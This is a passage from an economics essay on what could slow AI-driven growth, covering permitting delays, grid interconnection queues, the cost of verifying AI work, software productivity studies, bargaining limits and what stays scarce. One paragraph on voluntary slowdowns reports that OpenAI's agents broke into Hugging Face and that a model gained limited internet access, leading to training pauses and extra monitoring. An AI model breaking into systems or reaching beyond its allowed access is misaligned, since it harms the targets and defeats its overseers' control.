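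Experts and advocates disagree about how much these reviews hold back the economy. Full impact statements make up only about 1% of federal environmental reviews, according to the White House (2025). The Center for Progressive Reform, which opposes weakening the law, argues that environmental review is rarely the main cause of a project's delay. But the 1% includes many of the projects that a rapid expansion would need. The renewable-energy association ACORE looked at projects in a federal programme meant to speed up permits and found that half of those whose reviews had taken more than four and a half years were transmission lines (*Permitting Comments for Senate Environment and Public Works Committee*).

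ACORE also says that agencies lengthen their reviews to protect them from lawsuits, which can add years. There is some evidence that this helps. The R Street Institute (2021), a think tank that favours free markets, found that agencies with short reviews, such as the Forest Service, were 1.4 times as likely to end up in court as other agencies. Longer preparation was also associated with more court victories. The comparison is rough because a logging plan and a motorway attract different opponents.

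Agencies may win because they have considered every objection in writing, in which case AI could give them the same protection in days. But faster drafting would not help if they win because the extra years gave them time to compromise with their opponents.

### Waiting for the grid

A developer can have every environmental permit and still be unable to sell electricity. Grid operators first study what new equipment each proposed power plant would require and decide who should pay for it. The lists of projects going through these studies are called interconnection queues (Berkeley Lab, *Queued Up*, 2025). Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association, puts the median time in a queue at 60 months in 2025, up from 20 months in 2005.

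Grid connection studies took more than three years in most regions in 2023, according to PV Tech's *US grid connection backlog, dominated by solar, grows to 2.6TW in 2023*. Only 19% of the projects that applied between 2000 and 2018 were operating by the end of 2023, so grid operators were studying about five projects for every one that developers built. When a developer drops out, the operator may have to recalculate which grid upgrades the remaining projects need and how much each developer owes. Software could speed up these calculations considerably, but the grid would still need the new lines and transformers.

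The queues have started to shrink. Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026) reports that developers withdrew 733 gigawatts of proposed power plants in 2025 and that waiting times improved in the first half of 2026. New federal rules that require larger deposits and proof that a developer controls a site may be partly responsible. Berkeley Lab's *Queued Up* (2026) says it is too early to measure the full impact of the reforms.

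Large users of electricity also need permission to connect to the grid. By August 2026, more than 1,800 projects had asked to draw 474 gigawatts from the Texas grid, according to *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit* (Casper, 2026). This was more than five times the grid's record demand of 91 gigawatts, and about 90% of the requested power was for data centres.

On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data-centre projects and told regulators not to connect any more until it was complete. Developers had to disclose who owned and financed each project, how much power and water it would use, and how they would limit noise and traffic (Texas Public Radio, *Gov. Greg Abbott pauses new data centers until energy, water usage audit*, 2026). ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, postponed its first joint study of large users. ERCOT had already planned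 an audit (Cobler, *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*, 2026), but Abbott's order changed the timetable and added requirements.

In September Abbott also stopped the state from issuing environmental permits for data centres. Officials began issuing them again in mid-November. The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* explains that the grid pause was separate. At the end of November there was still no public sign that it had ended, although a widely shared story claimed that the whole freeze was over. ERCOT's reports are due by 10 December, more than four months after the order, and the state's utility commissioners plan to discuss them a week later.

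AI could prepare most of those disclosures in an afternoon. It could also help ERCOT find the projects worth studying. In September ERCOT provisionally gave its highest priority to 204 projects requesting 66 gigawatts and left 373 projects requesting 302 gigawatts out of the joint study. But the grid has never supplied more than 91 gigawatts, and better analysis would not enable it to meet every request. Texans would also still have to accept living near the data centres.

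### Whether the rules would give way

Those who expect rapid growth reply that governments would change the rules once enough was at stake. If ten good cancer drugs were waiting for approval instead of one, far more people would die during each month of delay, and voters might notice. The Covid vaccines show how quickly governments can act. Environmental rules have changed even without an emergency: in 2023 Congress set a two-year deadline for full environmental impact statements, and in 2025 the Supreme Court told judges to defer more to agencies' reviews.

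Larger gains don't always lead to looser rules. The gains from building more homes in expensive cities have been large for decades, but many of the people who would live in those homes can't vote in the towns that block construction, while existing homeowners can. In Texas, the rush to build data centres led the governor to stop connecting them to the grid.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) argues that growth of 30% a year would require a change of regime and massive violations of property rights, because present institutions could not cope. That probably goes too far, since governments can compensate owners and change laws in advance. But institutions would still move slowly relative to the economy, which at that rate would expand by 78% during a single 2.2-year environmental review. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, compares political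 institutions facing AI to Tolkien's Treebeard, a talking tree who takes a whole day to greet another.

Established businesses would have more reason to defend the rules that protect them. In 2023 American estate agents still took nearly 6% of the price of most homes, or about $24,000 on a $400,000 house, though Dourado had expected the internet to undercut them. If AI could do the same work for $1,000, agents would lose up to $23,000 a sale, so they would be willing to spend a lot to keep it out. Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, warns that AI may not make growth take off without competition policy and changes to political institutions.

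Another reply is that AI needs only one place with permissive rules to get started. Companies can test a drug in whichever country approves the trial soonest, as Insilico did in China. The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) notes that about 50 Texas counties lie outside ERCOT's region, and that the pause might not apply to data centres there or to those with their own power supply. Success in one place would also press others to follow. This works best for things that can move. A family that needs a home in London gains little from easy planning permission in Texas. A place with light rules can also fill up, as Texas did when it became the country's fastest-growing data-centre market.

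Agencies could use AI themselves. Suppose a permit office receives 100 applications a year, decides 90 and has a backlog of 240. If AI doubles the office's speed to 180 decisions a year and applications stay at 100, the backlog clears in three years. But AI also makes applications cheaper to prepare. If they rise to 200 a year, the backlog grows by 20 a year, twice as fast as before.

AI also makes objecting cheaper. By late 2025, a British company was selling AI-written objections to planning applications for £45. A neighbour who once sent a paragraph can now send twenty pages that cite the relevant policies, and officials may have to answer every point. AI can help them respond, but if more objections lead to lawsuits, it can't make judges available sooner.

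Officials can charge money to replace the effort that used to discourage weak applications. To join ERCOT's joint study, most large projects had to put up $50,000 of security per megawatt, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). A 500-megawatt data centre would need $25 million, which should deter a developer who is unlikely to build. Charging objectors is harder, because a fee high enough to stop frivolous complaints would also stop poor people with good ones.

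### Delay that is worth having

Some of the waiting protects people. In 1960 an American company asked the FDA for permission to sell thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. The reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better evidence that it was safe. While she withheld approval, doctors abroad discovered that the drug damaged unborn babies. It caused serious birth defects in more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few of them were born in the United States.

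Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what it is likely to reveal. Suppose a drug would save 1,000 lives a year, and another year of testing would certainly detect any hidden fault. If there is a 5% chance of a fault that would kill 30,000 people before doctors noticed, the extra year would prevent 1,500 deaths on average, more than the 1,000 lives lost by delaying the drug. If AI analysis of the molecule lowered the estimated chance to 2%, the extra year would prevent only 600 deaths on average. Provided regulators had good reason to trust that estimate, they should then approve the drug without the extra year of testing.

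AI companies have begun to accept delays of this kind in their own work. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support international tools for slowing automated AI development. In August OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training, after its agents had broken into the AI company Hugging Face. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring added about 20% to the computing needed for the work it covered. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. Later that month OpenAI stopped training its most capable models because one had gained limited access to the internet. It resumed on 1 October after 11 days,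 according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic has since postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), though UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues. These delays are short compared with a two-year environmental review, and the companies chose them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of ad hoc decisions. Amodei now wants a law that would block the training of models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities. A delay under such a law could last much longer than the voluntary ones, because it would end only when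 the company met the standard.

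## Checking, deciding and coordinating

Even where the law requires no permit, somebody has to decide whether to rely on what an AI system produces. Suppose an insurer's AI takes an hour to write a new formula for pricing car insurance. Before the insurer can earn anything from the formula, an actuary has to check it, the sales and finance departments have to agree to it, and a manager has to accept responsibility for any losses.

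The time it takes to check each piece of work limits how much AI can raise output. In a hypothetical team of five, four people write reports and one reviews them. A report takes four hours to write and one to review, so the team finishes one an hour. If AI writes the reports without taking any staff time and all five people become reviewers, the team finishes five an hour. If AI's reports take twice as long to check, perhaps because their mistakes are harder to spot, the team finishes only two and a half an hour.

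### The cost of doing and the cost of checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, build a theory of growth around this problem. They compare two costs for every task. The cost of having AI do it falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of having a person verify the result is

$$c_H = \frac{w\,t}{S}$$

where w is the checker's wage, t is how long a mistake takes to show, and S is the checker's experience. A compiler reports some errors within milliseconds, while a venture capitalist may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. The wait is costly because somebody is responsible for the outcome until then. By this formula, checking a decision whose results take five years to appear costs about 1,800 times as much as checking one whose results appear the next day.

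A firm uses AI for a task when AI costs less than a person. It pays for checking only up to a budget that depends on how much a failure would cost the firm itself. That gives four kinds of task:

| | Checking is affordable | Checking costs too much |
|---|---|---|
| **AI is cheaper** | AI does the work and people verify it | AI does the work and nobody verifies it |
| **People are cheaper** | People do the work and others can verify it | People do the work and others have to trust them |

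In the model, only verified AI work adds to output. The rest can do harm, and the amount of harmful work is

$$X = (1-\tau)(1-s)L$$

where L is the amount of AI labour, s is the share that people verify, and τ measures how closely AI does what people want. If τ is 0.9 and people verify half the work, 5% of AI's labour is wasted or harmful. Firms still have a reason to use unverified AI when customers or the public would bear most of the damage.

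Catalini and colleagues expect the unverified share to grow because people learn to check work partly by doing it, and AI is taking over the routine jobs in which beginners learn. If people did 80% less of this work and no training replaced it, their experience would eventually drop by 80%, and each check would cost five times as much at the same wage. But if 5% of experience fades each year, the first half of that drop would take about 14 years, which leaves time to set up other training.

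The theory's main conclusion is that people's capacity to verify strictly caps the value AI can create. But its equations combine human judgement with verified work at a σ of 1, so they impose no cap as long as people can verify some fixed share of what AI does. If judgement and verified work have equal weights, a hundredfold increase in verified work raises effective labour tenfold. The equations also assume that the cost of a check doesn't rise with the number of checks, which leaves out the backlog reviewers could face, though the text discusses it. Whether verification caps the value AI can create therefore depends on σ and on how much of the checking AI can do.

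### When AI can check AI

Machines can check some work better than people can. Catalini and colleagues give mathematical proofs as an example of "easy verification", where checking an answer is much easier than finding it. With the Yang–Mills proof, the physicists only had to confirm that the Lean code stated the right problem. Programmers can run thousands of automatic tests on a piece of software, but no test will settle whether a firm should enter the Brazilian market.

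For work of that kind, an AI reviewer has to use judgement, and it may make the same mistakes as the AI that did the work. Suppose AI makes a serious mistake in 10% of jobs and an AI reviewer catches 90% of mistakes. If the reviewers' errors are independent, one reviewer leaves mistakes in 1% of jobs and a second cuts that to 0.1%. But if half the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that all the models share, which no reviewer catches, one reviewer leaves mistakes in 5.5% of jobs, and adding more reviewers can't bring that below 5%.

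Catalini and colleagues assume that shared errors are a large problem but do not measure them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim and colleagues, 2025) does. On one set of test questions, when two models both answered wrongly, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models choosing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when they came from different companies. People also make the same errors as each other. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson compared 27 versions of a program that students had written separately, and found that they failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would explain.

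A firm can reduce shared errors by giving the reviewer evidence that the author didn't have, such as the result of running the code. It can also have people check a random sample of the work. If a reviewer examines 100 randomly chosen jobs and finds no faults, she can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of all the jobs are faulty, whether there are ten thousand or ten million. Human checking therefore doesn't always need to grow with AI's output. But sampling works badly for rare disasters. If one job in 10,000 would bankrupt the firm, a sample of 100 would miss the problem 99% of the time.

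The law adds a different obstacle, because an AI system can't pay damages or lose a licence. In 2022 Air Canada's chatbot gave a grieving customer wrong information about discounted fares. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, but a Canadian tribunal rejected this in 2024 and made the airline pay.

The ruling made the company responsible without requiring a person to read every answer. If an unreviewed answer causes $50,000 of damage once in 10,000 cases, the expected cost is $5 a case, so it makes more sense for a firm to insure against the damage than to pay someone $20 to check each answer. A firm that is responsible for its answers needs people to check them mainly when a licence or contract requires it, or when nobody can estimate the risk. The risk is harder to insure when many firms use the same model, because one flaw could produce thousands of claims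 at once.

### From written code to finished software

AI has automated more knowledge work in software than in any other field, so software offers the best evidence on what happens to the extra output. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website for storing and sharing code. Microsoft's usage records showed when many of these developers started using each kind of AI tool. The researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools, and compared how the two developers' output changed.

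The table shows developers' output after they adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside them, and agents that work alone, as a multiple of what it would otherwise have been.

| Stage of production | Output |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests (changes submitted for review) | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 1.3 |

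Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with a chain of stages, each of which combines the previous stage's output with new effort. Their results fit a σ of 0.25 between incoming work and new effort, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti chose for tasks across the economy. If the two have equal weights, unlimited incoming work alone would raise a stage's output by only 26%. Doubling the work that reaches the final stage would raise releases by 21%, and doubling the work that reaches the stage before it would raise them by about 9%. On these numbers, AI that helped review and release software would be worth more than AI that wrote even more code.

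Some of the shrinkage may come from the way the study counts output. AI often writes longer code than a person would, so the first row of the table exaggerates the gain. Releases also vary in size, and if developers now put more into each one, the 30% understates what users receive. The estimate of σ is based on the assumption that all the shrinkage comes from complementarity, so it could be too low. Still, the gap between 180% and 30% is large enough that some of it is probably real.

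Much of the new software found few users. Demirer and colleagues also tracked new apps in the Apple, Google and Chrome stores and on the download site SourceForge. New apps became more common from mid-2025, especially in the Apple and Chrome stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four sites. More of the new apps failed to reach a modest audience. The apps may have been poor, or people may need longer to find the good ones. If people need longer, buyers' attention is another weak link, which better code review would not fix.

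### A company that doubled its output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed one software company from January 2024 to April 2026, using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to use AI to double the number of pull requests each engineer completed. The company didn't limit spending on AI tools.

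The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026. To separate AI's effect from other changes, He and colleagues measured how each developer's output changed after adopting AI, relative to coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Output rose by about 12% at first and kept growing as developers used the tools more. Their main estimate is that AI had raised output by 46% by April 2026.

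The exact size of the gain is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. With two stricter methods, the average gain after adoption was only 14% to 18%, and the higher figure was not statistically significant. However, developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces. The typical pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and features and bug fixes increased at least as fast as routine maintenance.

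Reviewers could not keep up with the company's pull requests, which rose 3.1-fold while the number of human reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company mostly filled the gap with AI reviewers.

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Because the total number of pull requests tripled, people still commented on about two-thirds more of them than before. But the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

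So far He and colleagues have found no sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow AI-written changes with a bug fix than with a new feature. But these measures would miss security holes and code that works today but will be hard to modify in three years. AI reviewers may therefore be good enough, in which case human checking was never a firm limit, or the company may be building up the hidden faults that Catalini and colleagues predict. Records of breakdowns and repairs over several years could show which is true.

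He and colleagues found that pull requests doubled at this company. That is compatible with the GitHub study, in which pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases rose 30%. He and colleagues have no figures for what customers received or what the company earned from the extra work.

Open-source projects show a less consistent fall in human review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined AI-related code from 224 organisations. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. For those that did, the share was typically 8 percentage points lower. Weighting the results by contributor removes this difference, so it may have more to do with which contributors use AI than with how reviewers treat AI's code. More worryingly, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written jointly by people and AI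 closed without an explicit review. Contributors with little responsibility for a project got these changes approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than its core members did.

### How quickly organisations change

Surveys of other industries show a similar gap between what individuals produce and what their employers gain, though the evidence is weaker. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), eight in ten respondents said AI had made them more productive, but only 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's operating profit. That share was about the same as the 39% that Singla, Sukharevsky and colleagues (2025) reported for McKinsey's previous survey.

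The 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses, so a difference of two points could easily be chance. Respondents estimated their own productivity and their employers' profits, and answers to the profit question would not show a small gain becoming a large one. Many organisations had also barely started adopting AI. According to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*, only 10% of respondents said their organisations used AI agents on a large scale in software engineering, and 3% in manufacturing. A flat result may therefore reflect slow adoption more than what AI can do for a firm that has adopted it.

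In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect adoption to stay slow. They separate three steps: researchers invent a method, companies turn it into useful products, and people and organisations change how they work. A better model speeds up the first step, and perhaps the second. The third takes longer because staff have to learn when to trust the product, managers have to redesign jobs, and somebody has to rewrite the rules about who is responsible. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI could matter as much as electricity did, but that its effects would take decades.

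One example is software designed to warn hospitals when patients were developing sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The developer had reported good results, but when outside researchers tested it at a hospital, it missed two-thirds of the cases and produced many false alarms. Hospitals have good reason to adopt such tools slowly, because they learn how well a tool works only by using it on their own patients.

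Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against judging adoption by the number of users. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of all working hours. That survey predates the agents that now do long programming jobs. The company that He and colleagues studied reached its target in ten months, which is slow compared with the release of new models but far less than decades. However, the case was unusually favourable, with generous budgets, no physical product and managers who wanted the change.

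New firms might avoid the delay altogether. An insurer founded this year has no old computer system to replace and no department to retrain. It could organise its work so that AI does most of it and machines can check most of the results, then hire a few people for the rest. If its prices were much lower, customers would switch to it, and the economy would change even if no old insurer reorganised. Electric motors took decades to raise productivity much, partly because owners kept factories that still worked, but office software is much cheaper to abandon than a factory.

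Some evidence supports this. Lucia Foster, John Haltiwanger and C. J. Krizan found that almost all the growth in output per worker in American retailing during the 1990s came from new shops replacing less productive ones that closed. At the company He and colleagues studied, AI raised output by 44% in code projects begun since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the second gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. Starting from scratch seems to make AI more useful, although the newer projects also used more modern programming languages.

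But many of the productive new shops belonged to existing national chains, which already had money, suppliers and a reputation. A new firm has to build these. If it starts with 0.1% of its market and doubles its share every year, reaching half the market takes nine years. The app stores show how hard it can be to win customers even when making a product has become cheap.

The best-known fast-growing AI firms mostly sell AI itself. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor and had about 300 employees, reported in November 2025 that its annualised revenue had passed $1 billion. That is over $3 million per employee, but much of the money went to the companies whose models Cursor used. Anysphere's growth shows that a small firm can now expand very quickly, but not that one could take over hospitals or insurance, where customers care about a firm's record and regulators decide who may operate.

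### Agreements that more thinking cannot settle

Both new and old firms have to reach agreements with other people, and some of these fail even when everyone has thought hard enough. For example, two divisions of a company may want the same budget. If each uses AI to make a stronger case for its own project, the chief executive will have better reports to work from, but one division will still not get the budget it wants.

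Private information causes a subtler problem. Suppose a power company wants to run a cable across a farmer's field. The lowest price the farmer would accept is equally likely to be anything from nothing to $100,000, and so is the most the company would pay. Each knows only their own figure. A deal would benefit both whenever the company's figure is higher, which happens half the time. But the farmer has a reason to overstate their figure, and the company to understate its own.

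The economists Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no bargaining procedure can secure every worthwhile deal in such a case if both sides are free to walk away and nobody subsidises them. The best possible procedure completes a deal only when the company's figure exceeds the farmer's by at least $25,000. That happens 28% of the time, so about 44% of the worthwhile deals fail. Because these are the smaller deals, the procedure still achieves 84% of the possible gains. Cleverer negotiators can't improve on this, because the result holds even when both sides bargain perfectly.

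Agreement is harder to reach when many people have to consent. If the cable crosses 50 farms and each owner independently has a 98% chance of agreeing, all 50 agree only 36% of the time. Owners may also hold out on purpose, because once 49 have signed, the last can demand most of the project's profit.

Those who expect AI to help with coordination start from Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree to any change that made them better off overall, with the winners compensating the losers. Suppose a data centre would be worth $3 million to its developer and would do $500 of harm to each of 2,000 households, or $1 million in total. The developer could compensate them all and still gain $2 million. If lawyers charge $1,000 to negotiate with each household, their fees use up that gain. If AI agents can do it for $10 a household, the fees come to $20,000.

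AI agents could also negotiate more persistently, offering each of the 50 farmers a different mixture of money, timing and route. If this raised each farmer's chance of agreeing from 98% to 99.5%, the chance of getting all 50 would rise from 36% to 78%. AI might also reduce the problem of private information. Both sides could open their records to an AI mediator that announced only whether a deal was possible and at what price, then erased what it had read. Myerson and Satterthwaite's result would no longer apply if the mediator could verify what the deal was worth to each side. It could do so for a company with detailed accounts, but not for a farmer whose attachment to a field isn't recorded anywhere.

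Evidence from real bargaining is limited to simpler cases. In a 2021 trial, Walmart used a chatbot made by Pactum to negotiate payment terms and discounts with 89 suppliers. The chatbot reached agreement with 64% of them, against a target of 20%, in an average of 11 days, and saved Walmart about 1.5% on what it spent with them. Walmart's buyers had never had time to negotiate with many of these small suppliers, so the chatbot produced agreements that would not otherwise have existed.

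For *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues tested bargaining between AI agents on a much larger scale. People competed by writing instructions for agents, which then negotiated with one another more than 100,000 times in invented situations. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached agreement more often, while domineering ones were better at claiming a larger share for themselves. Someone who expects to deal with the other side only once may therefore prefer a domineering agent, even though it makes agreement less likely.

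In both studies, two sides divided a gain, and either could walk away without stopping anyone else. A trial with dozens of landowners, real money and a project that any one of them could block would be a much better test of whether AI can make agreement easier to reach.

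## What stays scarce and who is paid for it

A farmer can ask a high price for letting a cable cross a field because nobody can make another field in the same place. A cable manufacturer with a full order book can also charge a lot, but only until a rival builds a factory. Scarcity is lasting, rather than a temporary shortage, if buyers couldn't get more of the thing even with plenty of money, plenty of time and unlimited cheap cognition.

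| Why it is scarce | Examples | Could money, time and thinking supply more? |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has built enough yet | Compute, electricity, robots | Yes, within years |
| Nature fixes the amount | Land in a particular place, some minerals | No, though people may find new deposits or substitutes |
| The law limits it | Licences, building permits, patents | Only if the law changes |
| Buyers want a person or the original | Care, live performance, status goods, someone's attention | No, because a copy is a different product |

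Compute belongs in the first row even though it has stayed expensive. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel says in *Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell* that an H100, an AI chip Nvidia launched in 2022, costs more to rent than it did three years ago, although much better chips are now available. He thinks smarter models have made each chip more useful. A resource's price can therefore stay high while its supply grows quickly, provided people keep finding new uses for it.

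Natural limits are often less strict than they seem. The amount of copper in the Earth's crust is fixed, but better surveys can find more of it and better chemistry can provide substitutes for some of it. Land is harder to replace, because a plot in the desert is no substitute for one in central Tokyo.

Scarcity created by law can disappear quickly. New York long limited the number of its taxis by requiring each to have a permit called a medallion, and in 2014 some medallions sold for more than $1 million. Then Uber and similar companies began offering rides without medallions, and within a few years the price of a medallion fell below $200,000.

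Some buyers want the original and still pay extra for mined diamonds, although laboratories make chemically identical ones and sell them for a fraction of the price. Attention is also scarce, because readers would have only 24 hours a day even if AI wrote a million good novels a year. *The Abundances and Scarcities of AGI* (Kirgis, 2026) quotes Herbert Simon's remark that information consumes the attention of the people who receive it.

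Winning also stays scarce. *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026), an essay by the economist Philip Trammell, lists armies, lawyers and marketing among the things people buy partly to get ahead of others. Even if AI gave both sides of a lawsuit a hundred times as much legal work, only one side could win.

Many products combine several kinds of scarcity. The price of a London house covers bricks, labour, land and planning permission, and cheap robots would reduce only the cost of building.

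### Scarce, expensive, or holding back growth

Scarcity alone doesn't make something valuable. A child's drawing is unique, but hardly anyone outside the family would pay for it. Something that delays production may also bring in very little money. A permit that delays a power station by three years might cost a few thousand dollars in fees, and nobody is paid the value of the electricity the station would have produced.

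Most of an economy's income can also go to a scarce input while people on average become much richer. Suppose an economy produces only factory goods and personal care. People spend 80% of their income on goods and 20% on care, and the elasticity of substitution between the two, σ, is 0.5. Machines then multiply the output of goods by ten, while the hours of care stay the same.

| | Before | After |
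|---|---|---|
| Average living standard | 1.00 | 3.57 |
| Income from factory goods | 0.80 | 1.02 |
| Income from care | 0.20 | 2.55 |
| Care's share of income | 20% | 71% |

Most of the income goes to care because goods have become so cheap relative to it, as the cost-share rule predicts. But income from factory goods has also risen, by 28%.

If the scarce input were land, the figures would be the same, but 71% of income would go to landowners. A former factory worker who owned no land or machines might get nothing from the growth, even though the average living standard had more than tripled.

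In this example, the scarce input limits growth, because no quantity of factory goods could raise living standards more than fivefold. Scarce land doesn't always limit growth. Suppose a town has 1,000 houses with a sea view. If incomes triple, buyers may bid up the price of those houses fourfold, which moves money from buyers to owners without making any factory less productive. Expensive land slows growth when people need it to produce things, or when workers can't afford to live near the firms where they would be most productive.

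### Imas's argument for human work

Alex Imas is an economist at the University of Chicago and director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do any work a person can.) In *What will be scarce?* (2026), he argued that people would still have plenty of paid work even if machines could produce almost everything. His argument has five steps.

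1. AI makes standardised goods and services cheap.
2. Lower prices leave people with more money to spend on other things.
3. As people get richer, they spend a larger share of their income on things they value partly because a particular person, or any person, provides them.
4. Machines can't take over this work completely, because removing the person would remove part of what the customer is paying for.
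5. Spending and jobs therefore move into what Imas calls the relational sector, which includes teaching, nursing, therapy, childcare and hospitality.

His model for this is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so spending and jobs moved to other industries.

The third step depends on income elasticity, the percentage by which demand for something rises when income rises by 1%. If the elasticity is above 1, people spend a larger share of their income on that thing as they get richer. For example, a household that spends 20% of its income on relational services with an elasticity of 1.5 would spend 28% on them after its income doubled, if prices stayed the same.

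Imas cites several studies as evidence that these elasticities are high. Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri estimate that rising incomes account for over 75% of the historical shift from farming to manufacturing and then services, and changes in relative prices for the rest. In American spending data for 2022, the richest fifth of households spent about 4.3 times as much in total as the poorest fifth, and the gap was much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. Joachim Hubmer finds that richer households spend a larger share of their budgets on goods and services that take a lot of labour to produce.

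This is good evidence that richer people buy more services, but weaker evidence that they want a person to provide them. Many customers are happy to deal with a machine for services such as banking and telephone calls. Restaurants, schools and hospitals have needed people because no machine could do the work, so past spending can't show how many customers would pay extra for a person once a machine could do the work just as well.

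Imas has tested that preference in experiments. With Kristof Madarasz, he found that people offered roughly twice as much for the same product when they learned that some others, chosen at random, would not be able to buy it. With Graelin Mandel, he had people bid for art prints. They bid 44% more for a human-made print when it was the only copy, but only 21% more for an AI-made one. He thinks people assume that anything made by AI could always be copied.

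These results fit art and luxury goods better than most of the jobs on Imas's list, because the experiments measured exclusivity. Patients may value a nurse's kindness or company, but they don't usually value her for being unavailable to other patients. Imas also cites Starbucks, which cut staff and automated more of its work, decided this was a mistake, and is hiring more baristas. This is one company's decision, but its thin profit margins gave it good reason to get it right.

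Imas estimates that education, care, hospitality and similar services employ nearly 50 million Americans, a little under a third of all workers. The estimate includes hospital accountants and restaurant dishwashers, whom customers rarely meet. He claims that workers' share of national income will remain substantial, but not that it will stay at its present level. He accepts that land, energy and compute may take a large part.

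His argument is about where the economy ends up, but workers could do badly on the way there. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *The economist who was terrified of AI just found a rare reason for hope*, that the outcome depends heavily on the speed of change. When telephone companies automated their switchboards between 1920 and 1940, many operators found other work, but at lower pay.

### Trammell's objections

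Trammell, head of economics at Epoch AI, agrees that Imas's outcome is possible. In his essay, he describes people who can get at most ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and only one from human services. If human work stays fixed at one unit, human services take 9% of spending with one unit of machinery, 52% with five, and 99% with ten. People soon have nearly all the machine-made goods they want, so they spend the rest of their money on human services.

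He doesn't expect this to happen, mainly because inventors keep creating new things to buy. In their joint interview with Patel, he imagined a Mongolian economist in 1400 trying to predict how people would spend their money once machines could do much more work. The economist knows about horses, yurts, yogurt and singers. Because people want only so much yogurt, he predicts that the rich will spend nearly everything on singers. Instead, people spent their money on things he could not have imagined, and singers still earn a negligible share. Arts, entertainment and recreation together make up 1.1% of American GDP, and the sector's wages are less than 0.6%.

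Imas replied that singers and ballerinas are the wrong comparison. A doctor fills in insurance forms, calls drug companies and talks to patients. AI could do the first two tasks, but patients might still pay more to hear a diagnosis from a person. In that case, the doctor's job would become more relational instead of disappearing.

That makes the category much larger. How much larger depends on what people would pay to keep a person involved, and Imas says nobody has collected that data. He wants researchers to offer people the same service with and without a human in each task and measure the difference in what they will pay. Patel pointed out that such a survey can't cover products nobody has invented yet.

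Imas also argues that replacing people differs from replacing horses. Passengers wanted transport and didn't mind when an engine replaced the horse, but replacing a therapist may make the service worth less. Trammell's essay gives the counterexample of passengers who already prefer a driverless Waymo to an Uber. They would take the Waymo even if the Uber were free, because they can't ride in both at once. Similarly, sufficiently good machine-made entertainment could empty the theatres without anyone coming to dislike actors, because an evening at the theatre would mean giving up something better.

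Trammell's second objection is that some people never feel they have enough capital. Most would eventually stop wanting more machines, but some want to explore space, spread a religion or just own more. These people save more than others, so their share of all wealth grows. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes. One reinvests everything and her wealth grows by 10% a year, while the other spends half his return on human services and his grows by 5%. After 50 years she has about ten times as much as he does. If she buys only machines, most of the pair's spending will go to machines, whatever he buys.

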